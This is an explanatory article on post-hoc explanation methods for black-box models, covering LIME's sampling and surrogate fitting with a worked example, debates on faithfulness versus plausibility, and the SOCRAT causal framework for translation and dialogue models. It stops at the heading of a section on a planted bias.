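# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models: LIME, causal explanations of sequence outputs, and how far to trust them

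## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would it mean to trust one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, worked out by a separate procedure afterward. Banks, hospitals and courts use models whose workings nobody can follow or a vendor keeps secret, and the people who must act on the output or live with it often want to know what it is based on. Many post-hoc methods study the model using only its inputs and outputs. They send it altered versions of the input, record how the output changes, and summarize the pattern in a short form, such as a few words with weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this by fitting a simple model around one prediction. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola,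 2017) extended the idea to models that produce whole sentences.

### The model from outside

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter has two labels, while a program that routes customer complaints may have dozens. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and predict the one with the highest probability. According to *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a business customer typically submits text through an interface and gets back the probabilities. The customer can't see the model's parameters, intermediate calculations or gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the input. The probabilities are only the model's scores, so a filter that returns 0.93 for "spam" may be wrong about such messages much more than 7% of the time.

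A sequence-to-sequence model takes a text and returns another text. Machine translation is the standard example, but chatbots do this too. Such a model is harder to explain because its output has no fixed size and can't be summarized by a single number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that one must decide which parts of the output to explain as well as how to explain them. In a translation, for example, one German word may depend on the English verb, and the next on a noun at the far end of the sentence.

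Models of both types are often black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box. Some models are too complicated for anyone to understand, as a large neural network is even if its makers publish every parameter. Others are secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that a person could follow the calculation if the company released it. Many commercial language models are both complicated and secret. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), scoring parts of the input after the fact remains the main tool for people outside the company, because the commercial interfaces expose neither gradients nor attention weights (the numbers that govern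 how much each word draws on the others inside the network).

### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

Another way to learn why a model gave an output is to build a model that people can read. Rudin prints one in full, a list of rules that a learning algorithm found in criminal records from Florida. Checked in order, the rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the second rule is the entire reason for the prediction, so no separate procedure is needed to reconstruct it.

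*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton does not consider post-hoc explanations inferior. People also give them when they explain their own decisions, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. The practical advantage of post-hoc methods is that they don't change the model, so using them doesn't require sacrificing accuracy.

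Where liberty or health is at stake, Rudin wants builders to use readable models instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. Such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first, so anyone who suspects an error has two models to check. The argument is strong for tables of ages and prior offences, but much weaker for translation or open-ended conversation, where nobody has a rule list to offer. Models designed to be readable also need checking. Lipton observes that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree is as opaque as a network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, since researchers had put attention weights in that category until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the output.

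The rule list also describes the whole model, for every possible defendant, whereas most post-hoc explanations, such as LIME's, describe one prediction and may not hold elsewhere. In a lending model, income might matter most across all applicants yet make no difference to one with a recent bankruptcy, whom the model would refuse at any income. The explanation of that refusal should leave income out, and someone who read it as a description of the whole model would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. To judge a whole model, they propose looking at explanations of several well-chosen predictions.

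### Attributions and rationales

The most common type of explanation is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. "Sneeze" and "headache" have weights in favour of flu, and "no fatigue" has a weight against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge about flu and decide whether to accept the prediction.

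The simplest way to obtain such numbers needs nothing but queries. Zhang and colleagues delete one word at a time and record how far the probability of the original label falls:

importance of a word = P(label, given the full text) − P(label, given the text without that word)

Suppose a filter gives a message a 0.90 probability of being spam, and 0.55 after the word "prize" is deleted. The importance of "prize" is the difference, 0.35. A negative importance would mean that the word lowered the probability. A text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 queries, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

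The measured importance of "prize" depends on how we remove it. We could delete it, replace it with a neutral word, or average over many substitutes, and the numbers would differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions of this type.

A rationale is a subset of the input given as the basis for the prediction, without scores. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used beer reviews whose writers also rated the beer's look and smell. One reviewer gave five stars for look, and the rationale for predicting that rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short, and the model must reach nearly the same prediction from those words alone. Their rationales are not post-hoc, because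 they trained the model to pick out the words as part of making the prediction. But one can also get a rationale after the fact from an attribution, by keeping the few words with the highest scores. This leaves out evidence against the prediction, such as "no fatigue" in the flu example, so the doctor would no longer see that anything in the record counted against flu.

Explanations that point to parts of the input are often called "highlight explanations" in recent writing on language models. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes them from free-text explanations, where a model writes reasons in its own sentences and nothing ties those sentences to the words of the input.

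### Three objects of trust

Ribeiro and colleagues begin by distinguishing between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. Researchers still have to specify which they mean. In the user study *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, participants rated their trust in "the model's prediction", and the paper states that the question was not about the model as a whole or any decision someone might make with it.

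Lipton recounts a case in which one could trust a model's predictions without trusting it to guide treatment. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. This was correct under the usual care, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and they died less often. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would withdraw the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

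The explanation is a third thing to trust, and in practice users must trust it before they can use it to judge the other two. A doctor who rejects a flu prediction because the listed symptoms make no sense is relying on that list to be accurate. Rudin considers an explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90 per cent of cases. It is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. A faulty explanation may therefore lead users to reject a sound model or accept a bad one.

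*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a stated "contract", such as classifying correctly or not discriminating by race, if it is capable of keeping to that contract. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper's test is whether the user's trust would drop if the model were made worse. Trust inspired by an attractive interface, for example, might not drop, in which case it was unwarranted. By the same reasoning, an explanation can do its job by lowering people's trust in a model, provided the model deserves less trust.

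### Faithful and plausible

One might want an explanation to be both faithful and plausible. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, a definition that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) adopt in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors conflate the two and often do not say which one they are testing.

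*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses an invented case to show why plausibility and faithfulness must be kept separate. A language model trained on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and produces an explanation that cites the white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The explanation sounds medical, so the physician accepts the prediction without further scrutiny. In fact the prediction depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it does harm because it is convincing.

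If the physician instead saw the faithful explanation for the same prediction, "days since last visit", they might well think the explanation software had broken. Yet the explanation is accurate. It looks absurd because the model is flawed, and it would give the physician good reason to set the prediction aside. But a broken explanation of a sound model could look exactly the same, so the physician cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

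Faithfulness matters most when somebody uses the explanation as evidence. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to find out which spurious feature caused an error. An unfaithful explanation could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. They also discuss borrowers who are refused loans. American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Reasonable-sounding reasons that played no part in the decision would not meet this requirement. Lipton warns that anyone who tunes explanations to placate their audience may produce such reasons, deliberately or not, and compares them with admissions decisions that cite "leadership" to disguise discrimination.

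Matching the model's predictions is not enough for faithfulness either. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model built on race could reproduce many of the predictions. It would then give "because they are black" as the reason for a prediction that did not directly use race. Changing a defendant's race while keeping age and criminal history fixed would change the explanation model's prediction but not the black box's. Testing on altered inputs can therefore expose an error that comparing predictions on the original records would miss.

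### No answer key

Ideally, we would check an explanation against the correct one, but nobody has the correct explanation for a real black box. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

Asking people to mark the correct rationale by hand does not help, because they mark the text the model should have used. In the beer reviews, ratings for look and smell tend to rise and fall together, so a model could learn to predict the look rating partly from praise of the aroma. A faithful rationale would then include the sentence about aroma. Grading it against human markings of the sentences about appearance would count that sentence as a mistake and give a better score to an explanation that left it out.

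Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model's calculation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and the omission will matter on some inputs. Rudin takes this as a reason to give up on explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings. Jacovi and Goldberg start from the same premise but conclude only that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. This milder view seems more useful wherever no readable model can do the task, though it leaves open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

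An outsider can test an explanation's consequences. For example, if an attribution gives "headache" a large share in the flu prediction, then deleting the word should lower the probability, and one more query is enough to check. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that, for language models observed only through their replies, queries can support claims about which features of the input affect the output, but finding the mechanism responsible requires access to the model's internals.

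## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

Deleting one word at a time and querying the model again can reveal some of the words that matter to a prediction but miss others. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) uses as a test case a model that outputs 1 if a text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a text of exactly those three words, the model outputs 1, and it still does after any one of them is deleted, because either "food" or the other two words remain. Single deletions would therefore give every word an importance of zero, even though deleting all three changes the output.

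LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, creates thousands of altered texts, called perturbations, by deleting random combinations of words from the input. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the remaining words. This formula is a local surrogate, meaning it stands in for the black box near that one input, and its weights are the explanation.

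### Deleting words at random

Ribeiro and colleagues separate the features a classifier uses from the features a person sees in the explanation. A classifier may convert each word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The explanation has one feature for each distinct word in the text, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The original text is then a row of ones, and a perturbation is the same row with some ones changed to zeros.

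In the text version of the software, setting a word to zero deletes every copy of it. The explanation therefore gives "good" a single weight, even if the text contains both "good service" and "not good".

To make each perturbation, the software draws a number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, with every value equally likely, and deletes that many of them at random. By default it makes 5,000 perturbations. A text with 30 distinct words loses about half of them on average, so many perturbations barely resemble the original. The black box returns a probability for each perturbation. If there are several labels, LIME explains each one separately.

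LIME then gives each perturbation a weight according to how close it is to the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original text, z is the perturbation, and D is the distance between them. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly a perturbation's weight falls as D grows. The text version uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two rows of ones and zeros. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this distance depends only on how many words are deleted. When *s* of *d* distinct words are gone, D = 1 − √(1 − s/d). At the default bandwidth (σ² = 0.125 in this notation), a perturbation missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. A neighbourhood that includes texts missing half their words is only loosely "local", and a different bandwidth can produce a different explanation.

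### Fitting the surrogate

LIME chooses the surrogate that minimizes the sum of two terms, an error and a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The black box is f, and f(z) is its probability for the chosen label. G is the set of surrogates LIME can choose from, g is one of them, and g(z′) is its prediction from z′, the row of ones and zeros for the perturbation z. L sums over all the perturbations to measure how badly g imitates f, giving more weight to perturbations closer to x. Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, and ξ(x) is the surrogate LIME chooses as the explanation of x.

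The 2016 paper uses linear surrogates, which add up one weight for each word present. The software also fits an intercept, a constant that the surrogate predicts when all the words are removed. For these surrogates, the penalty Ω(g) is infinite if more than K words have non-zero weights and zero otherwise, so an explanation can use at most K words. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in most of their experiments, reasoning that nobody can take in hundreds of weights.

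Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every possible set of K words. For a text with 35 distinct words and K = 10, there are more than 180 million sets. LIME approximates this search with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. When the penalty is heavy enough, all the weights are zero. As the penalty is reduced, words begin to get nonzero weights, and LIME keeps the first K. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones for the chosen words by weighted least squares.

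The LIME package now differs from this procedure. According to its documentation, the Lasso method is only an option. By default, the program adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which lightly penalizes large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau find that this penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words. The method of selecting features could matter more, so a study that reports LIME explanations should say which one it used.

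### The food example by hand

The three-word text has only eight subsets, so we can query the model on all of them. For simplicity, we weight them equally. LIME would instead delete all three words in a third of its samples and give the empty text a weight of about 0.0003, so its numbers would differ. The equal-weight version still shows how a linear surrogate fits this model.

| Words left | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
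|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| food | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| about | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| everything | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| food, about | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| food, everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| about, everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| food, about, everything | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Each word is present in half of the subsets, and every combination of the other words appears equally often with it and without it. In this balanced case, the least-squares weight of a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

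food: 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75

about: 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25

everything: 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25

The model's average output is 5/8, or 0.625. Together, the words contribute on average half the sum of their weights, which is also 0.625, so the intercept is 0.

R² measures how well the surrogate fits, as the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The squared errors in the last column add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average add up to 1.875, so R² is 1 − 0.5/1.875, or about 0.73.

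The weight of 0.25 for "about" is an average of four effects, and it matches none of them. Adding "about" changes the output from 0 to 1 if "everything" is present and "food" is not, and changes nothing in the other three cases. An additive formula has to give a word the same contribution whatever else is in the text, so it cannot express that "about" and "everything" affect the output only together, or that the pair makes no difference once "food" is there. The surrogate's largest error is on "about everything", the one text where the pair decides the output. For the full text, whose prediction we wanted to explain, the surrogate gives 1.25, though the model can't output more than 1.

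A model that actually added 0.75 for "food" and 0.25 for each of the other words would get the same three weights, so someone who saw only the weights could not tell the two models apart.

Shortening the list loses more information. With K = 1, LIME would keep only "food" and fit again, which gives a weight of 0.75, an intercept of 0.25 and a lower R² of 0.60. The intercept now includes the average effect of the two missing words, so a reader who looks only at the list won't see it.

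### Images and tables

For images, the yes/no features are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain each label. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches that counted towards "electric guitar" suggested that its fretboard had caused the mistake.

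A patch is harder to remove than a word, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The 2016 paper greys patches out, and the software usually fills each one with its own average colour, which may not hide much. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent. When they covered all but one patch, the probability fell only to 77 per cent with average colours, but to 9 per cent with black. Average colours leave faint edges between patches, and the classifier could apparently still recognize the dog from them. LIME would probably give few patches much importance if it used average colours, but would give some a lot if it used black.

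Tables need a different kind of yes/no feature, since deleting an applicant's income makes little sense. The LIME software splits each numerical column into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the training data, and checks whether a value falls in the same bin as the original. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, give the example of a column with the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7". If the original value is 4, the explanation has a single feature for this column, "between 2 and 7", and a value in either of the other bins counts as its absence.

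Suppose LIME's explanation of a loan model's prediction has a positive weight for "income between 30,000 and 45,000". The weight means that an income in that band raises the score compared with an income outside it. The applicant still can't tell from this weight whether earning more would help, because 20,000 and 90,000 both count as outside.

The black box takes actual numbers as input, so the software has to turn each bin back into a value, which it draws at random from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Two perturbations with the same ones and zeros can therefore produce different outputs, a source of randomness that the text and image versions don't have.

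### Two limits stated in 2016

The first limit that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge comes from the yes/no features. For example, a model might label sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding some patches leaves the rest of the picture brown, so no single patch is the cause. LIME might spread small weights over many patches, but it has no feature for the colour of the whole picture, so more perturbations would not help.

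The second limit is that the surrogate is linear. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, as in the food example. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing the user the result. The LIME software returns R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. In the food example, the R² of 0.73 and the prediction of 1.25 would both warn the user that the formula has missed something, but they wouldn't show that "about" and "everything" work as a pair.

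### A family of surrogates

LIME's objective also allows nonlinear surrogates, such as decision trees or rule lists, but Ribeiro and colleagues left those for future work. Sokol and colleagues complain that people often equate LIME with surrogate explanation in general, when it is one combination of interchangeable parts. Their framework, bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself"), has separate modules for the yes/no representation, the sampling of perturbations and the model that generates the explanation.

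Changing one part of LIME can remove a problem or create one. With tabular data, sampling actual numbers first and then assigning them to bins avoids having to invent a value for each bin. But the sampler must then stay near the original row while still reaching cases that the black box treats differently, because a surrogate can't learn anything from samples that all get the same output.

Sokol and colleagues compared surrogates on points in two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue, with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) as the black box. Near one chosen point, a linear surrogate gave the two coordinates weights of −1.10 and 0.69, and misclassified part of the red crescent as blue. A decision tree surrogate followed the curved boundary much more closely. It also produced a rule that a person can check, which classifies the point as blue if its horizontal coordinate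 is at most 0.265 or its vertical coordinate is above 0.609.

A tree with four leaves also reproduces all eight outputs in the food example. It first splits on "food" and outputs 1 if the word is present. Otherwise it checks for "about" and then "everything", and outputs 1 only if it finds both. A linear surrogate with an extra term for every pair of words would do better than plain LIME, with an R² of about 0.93, but it would still miss the interaction among all three words.

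*LIMETREE* (2025) builds on this advantage. Its surrogate is a single tree in which each leaf holds the probabilities of several labels, whereas LIME fits a separate formula for each label, and those formulas may conflict. A tree with one leaf for every possible perturbation is guaranteed to match the black box on all of them if each row of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one input. Text and images meet this condition, but LIME's binned tables do not.

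Such a tree needs up to 2ᵈ leaves for *d* features, which is eight for the food example, 1,024 for ten patches of an image, and about 34 billion for a review with 35 distinct words. The guarantee is therefore useful only if someone first groups the input into a few meaningful parts. In *LIMETREE*'s experiments, however, smaller trees still imitated image and table classifiers more closely than LIME at two thirds of its complexity, even though LIME could use every feature.

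Trees are harder to read, however. In a pilot study, all eight participants rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and the tree difficult or very difficult. Yet they answered 25 per cent more questions about a model correctly with the tree than with LIME. Eight people are too few to settle which is better, but the results suggest that users can be comfortable with an explanation they have misread.

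Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list 48 variants and related techniques. Some change the features or the sampling, and others change the surrogate or how the result is displayed. Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, replaces weights with rules, such as "not bad" indicating a positive review. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the surrogate as the part that has received the most attention, and warns that a linear one may miss curved or hierarchical boundaries. Even a linear surrogate can be fitted in different ways. Sarpong and Commey note that certain weighted regressions compute Shapley values, which are each feature's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features.

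Choosing between LIME variants is hard. Knab and colleagues could find no public code for half of the techniques, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. As a result, the variants' improvements over standard LIME are much better documented than their improvements over one another.

### Choosing which predictions to explain

One explanation can reveal a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. But a user can read only a few explanations, and might choose ones that don't show the problem.

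Submodular pick is a procedure for choosing them. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. LIME first explains every document in a collection and puts the results in a table W, where W_ij is the size of the weight of word *j* in document *i*, ignoring its sign. The importance of a word across the collection is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The coverage of a set of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts once, however many explanations contain it. The aim is to find the set of B documents with the highest coverage.

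In the paper's example of five documents and five words, the explanation for the second document includes words 2 and 3. The explanation for the third document contains only those two words, so it adds nothing once the user has read the second. The procedure picks the fifth document next because its explanation introduces new words. Together, the explanations for the second and fifth documents cover four of the five words.

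Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections, so the procedure repeatedly adds whichever document increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a document never adds more coverage because the user has already seen others. This guarantees that the procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

The guarantee concerns the words in the explanations rather than the model's behaviour, so submodular pick can't find a pattern that LIME misses in every document. The table also ignores signs. If a word counts for a label in one document and against it in another, it is covered as soon as the user has seen either document, and the user could misunderstand how the model treats that word.

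The method is also expensive for an outsider who pays for each query. Explaining 1,000 documents with 5,000 perturbations each takes five million queries, even if the user reads only ten of the explanations. It is also hard to apply to images, because the third patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so the columns of the table don't line up. The 2016 paper suggests matching patches by features such as colour, but leaves this for future work.

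## How does the causal framework explain a translated sentence or a reply?

LIME explains one number at a time, such as the probability of "spam". A translation service returns a sentence, often without probabilities. One could still use LIME by choosing a word and scoring the output one if the translation contains it and zero if it doesn't. But a twenty-word translation would need twenty explanations, and the reader would have to work out which of them belong together.

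Deleting words at random is also riskier here. A spam filter can label a fragment, but a translator given "Students looked to class" has to produce a sentence from it, and the output may mostly reflect how the system handles broken English. Such a fragment is off-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model was trained on. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When its only input was the word "the", placed somewhere other than at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

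Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola developed SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer) in response to a question Jaakkola raised in MIT News' *How neural networks think*: "What does it even mean to perturb a sentence semantically?" SOCRAT writes new sentences similar to the original, has the black box translate or answer each one, and estimates which input words each output word depends on. The explanation is a set of groups, each linking a few input words to a few output words. A longer sentence gets more groups, but each should stay small enough to take in at once.

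Word aligners already link words in this way, having learned from large collections of translated sentences which words correspond in two languages. But an aligner describes the languages in general, while SOCRAT is meant to describe what one black box does with inputs close to one sentence. If a translation system had wrongly learned to associate "however" with informal French, an aligner trained on good translations would not reveal it.

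### Writing similar sentences

SOCRAT generates its perturbations with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The encoder gives each number a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. SOCRAT draws random values z around the means, and the decoder turns each draw into a sentence x̃:

z ~ N(μ, α·σ), x̃ = decode(z)

The scaling factor α controls how far the draws are from the original. The network is trained to decode nearby points into similar sentences, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder a small step could lead to a completely different sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained their network on 10 million English sentences and represented each sentence with 400 numbers.

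The generator reduces the problem of off-distribution inputs but doesn't remove it. For the input "Students said they looked forward to his class", the mildest changes include "Students said they looked forward to his history". With a larger α, the network produced "Producers said they looked forward to his cities", and later "What having they: visit to his language?"

The black box then processes every generated sentence. The translator comparison used 100 sentences per explanation and several other experiments used 50, while LIME uses 5,000 perturbations by default. The smaller samples require fewer queries but leave little data for estimating dozens of links.

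### One regression for each output word

Like LIME, SOCRAT turns each altered text into a row of ones and zeros for the original words. "Producers said they looked forward to his cities" gets a zero for "Students", a zero for "class" and ones for the rest. For each word *j* of the original output, a logistic regression then predicts whether that word appears in the new output:

P(output word j appears | x̃) = s(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ)

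s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here φᵢ is the one or zero for input word *i*, and *n* is the number of input words. The function s turns any sum into a probability. The coefficient θᵢⱼ measures how strongly output word *j* depends on input word *i*. If the coefficient is 2, for example, including the input word multiplies the odds of the output word by e², or about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent.

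The regression analyzes all the input words together, whereas a simpler method would compare one input word with one output word at a time. It can therefore discount a word that merely tended to appear with the one that mattered, but only if some inputs contain one of the two words without the other.

The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a bell curve of plausible values for each coefficient, and updates it with the data to get an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola centre the prior on a positive number because the data include the original sentence and its output, so every input word occurs with every output word at least once. When the sentences provide little information about a coefficient, its estimate stays near the prior's centre, so a weak link may come from the prior alone. The formula also has no constant term, so when a sentence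 keeps none of the original words, every output word gets a probability of one half, however unlikely it is.

### Cutting the graph into groups

The regressions produce a graph in which every input word has a link to every output word. An eight-word sentence with an eight-word translation has 64 links, too many to read. SOCRAT divides the words into groups and discards the links between groups, choosing the division that loses the least. For a whole number Γ, the objective is:

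minimize over groupings: Σ θᵢⱼcᵢⱼ + max over S with |S| ≤ Γ of Σ_(i,j)∈S θ̂ᵢⱼcᵢⱼ

The indicator cᵢⱼ is 1 if input word *i* and output word *j* are in different groups, and 0 if they are in the same group. The first sum is therefore the total strength of the discarded links. Limits on group size rule out the trivial solution of putting every word in one group, which would discard no links.

The second term accounts for uncertainty in the coefficients. Each coefficient has an interval θᵢⱼ ± θ̂ᵢⱼ, and S is a set of at most Γ links. The maximum is the most that the total strength of the discarded links could rise if up to Γ of them were at the top of their intervals. Suppose one grouping discards links with a total estimated strength of 1.0, but one of them could be 1.5 stronger than estimated. Another discards links with a total of 1.3, and none of them could be more than 0.2 stronger. With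 Γ = 0, the first grouping is better because it discards less. Setting Γ = 1 raises the totals to 2.5 for the first and at most 1.5 for the second, so the second is better.

If there are many groups, SOCRAT first shows those with the weakest links to the rest of the graph. A group can therefore rank high even if the links between its own words are also weak.

The whole procedure has to be repeated for every sentence. Vafa and colleagues say that both LIME and SOCRAT take a lot of computation for this reason. Later methods for generated text are designed to avoid fitting a new model each time.

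### Recovering pronunciations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola knew the answer in advance for two of the experiments. In the first, the black box was a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 English words, which turns a word such as "vowels" into the sounds V AW1 AH0 L Z. The task was to work out which letters produce which sounds. The perturbations were other dictionary words that differed from the original by at most two edits, so this experiment did not test the sentence generator.

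Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola linked letters to sounds by hand for 100 words and measured how much SOCRAT's links differed from theirs. With the robust grouping, SOCRAT's error rate was only about ten percentage points above that of an "oracle", a specialized aligner trained on the whole dictionary. This is a good result for a method that wasn't designed to align individual letters and sounds.

However, the hand-made links describe English spelling, which isn't quite the same as the black box's behaviour. In "hope", a person would probably link the vowel sound to "o" and not to the silent "e". But deleting the "e" gives "hop", which has a different vowel, so an explanation that linked "e" to the vowel would be right about the black box and still score worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, make a similar distinction for translation,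 and point out that alignment error can't be used to score an explanation of an output word that people align with nothing in the source sentence.

### Three translators, one of them human

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola next compared three English-German translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural network whose internals were available, and a native German speaker with 28 years' experience of German and 16 of English.

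The three translated "Students said they looked forward to his class" differently, but SOCRAT's groups mostly matched the same two phrases of the sentence. The coefficients were higher for the human. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the human translations were more coherent, perhaps because a person remembers the previous sentences and the automatic systems do not. The human was also told to translate word by word wherever a generated sentence made no sense, which may have contributed by tying each German word more closely to an English one.

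Nobody knew the correct groups for any of these translators. For the neural network, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's only check was a qualitative comparison with its attention weights. On one test sentence, the overall groups matched, though SOCRAT found weaker links for "to" and "for". SOCRAT also traced a placeholder for an unknown word in the output back to "appeals" in the input.

Agreement with attention is weak support, however. Li and colleagues tested several ways of selecting the words that a translation model relies on. They trained a second model to predict the translation model's next word from the selected words alone and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of words among which its prediction was split. For one translation model, the perplexity was 5.5 with words selected by removing each one and measuring the drop in probability, but 13.8 with words selected by attention.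 If attention misses much of what influences a translation, an explanation could match attention closely and still be unfaithful.

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) relied on the same resemblance to substitute attention scores for SOCRAT, which they found complicated to implement. A gradient-based method identified influential words better than attention did. Altering the words it ranked highest lowered translation quality by around one point more on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. This is evidence against attention, but He and colleagues never ran SOCRAT itself, so how it compares with gradients remains unknown.

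### A chatbot with stock replies

SOCRAT can also expose a bad model that looks good. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a deliberately weak dialogue system on about 14 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Most of its replies were short and repetitive, but some seemed sensible, such as "I don't know" in response to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?"

In SOCRAT's explanation, only "What" and "you" in the question had much effect on this reply. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that the system had probably memorized a connection between question words and stock responses, and its attention weights showed the same pattern. MIT News reports that the system would answer "I don't know" to any sentence beginning with a word such as "who" or "what". Sending it unrelated questions that start with "what" would test this without relying on SOCRAT or attention.

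### A planted bias

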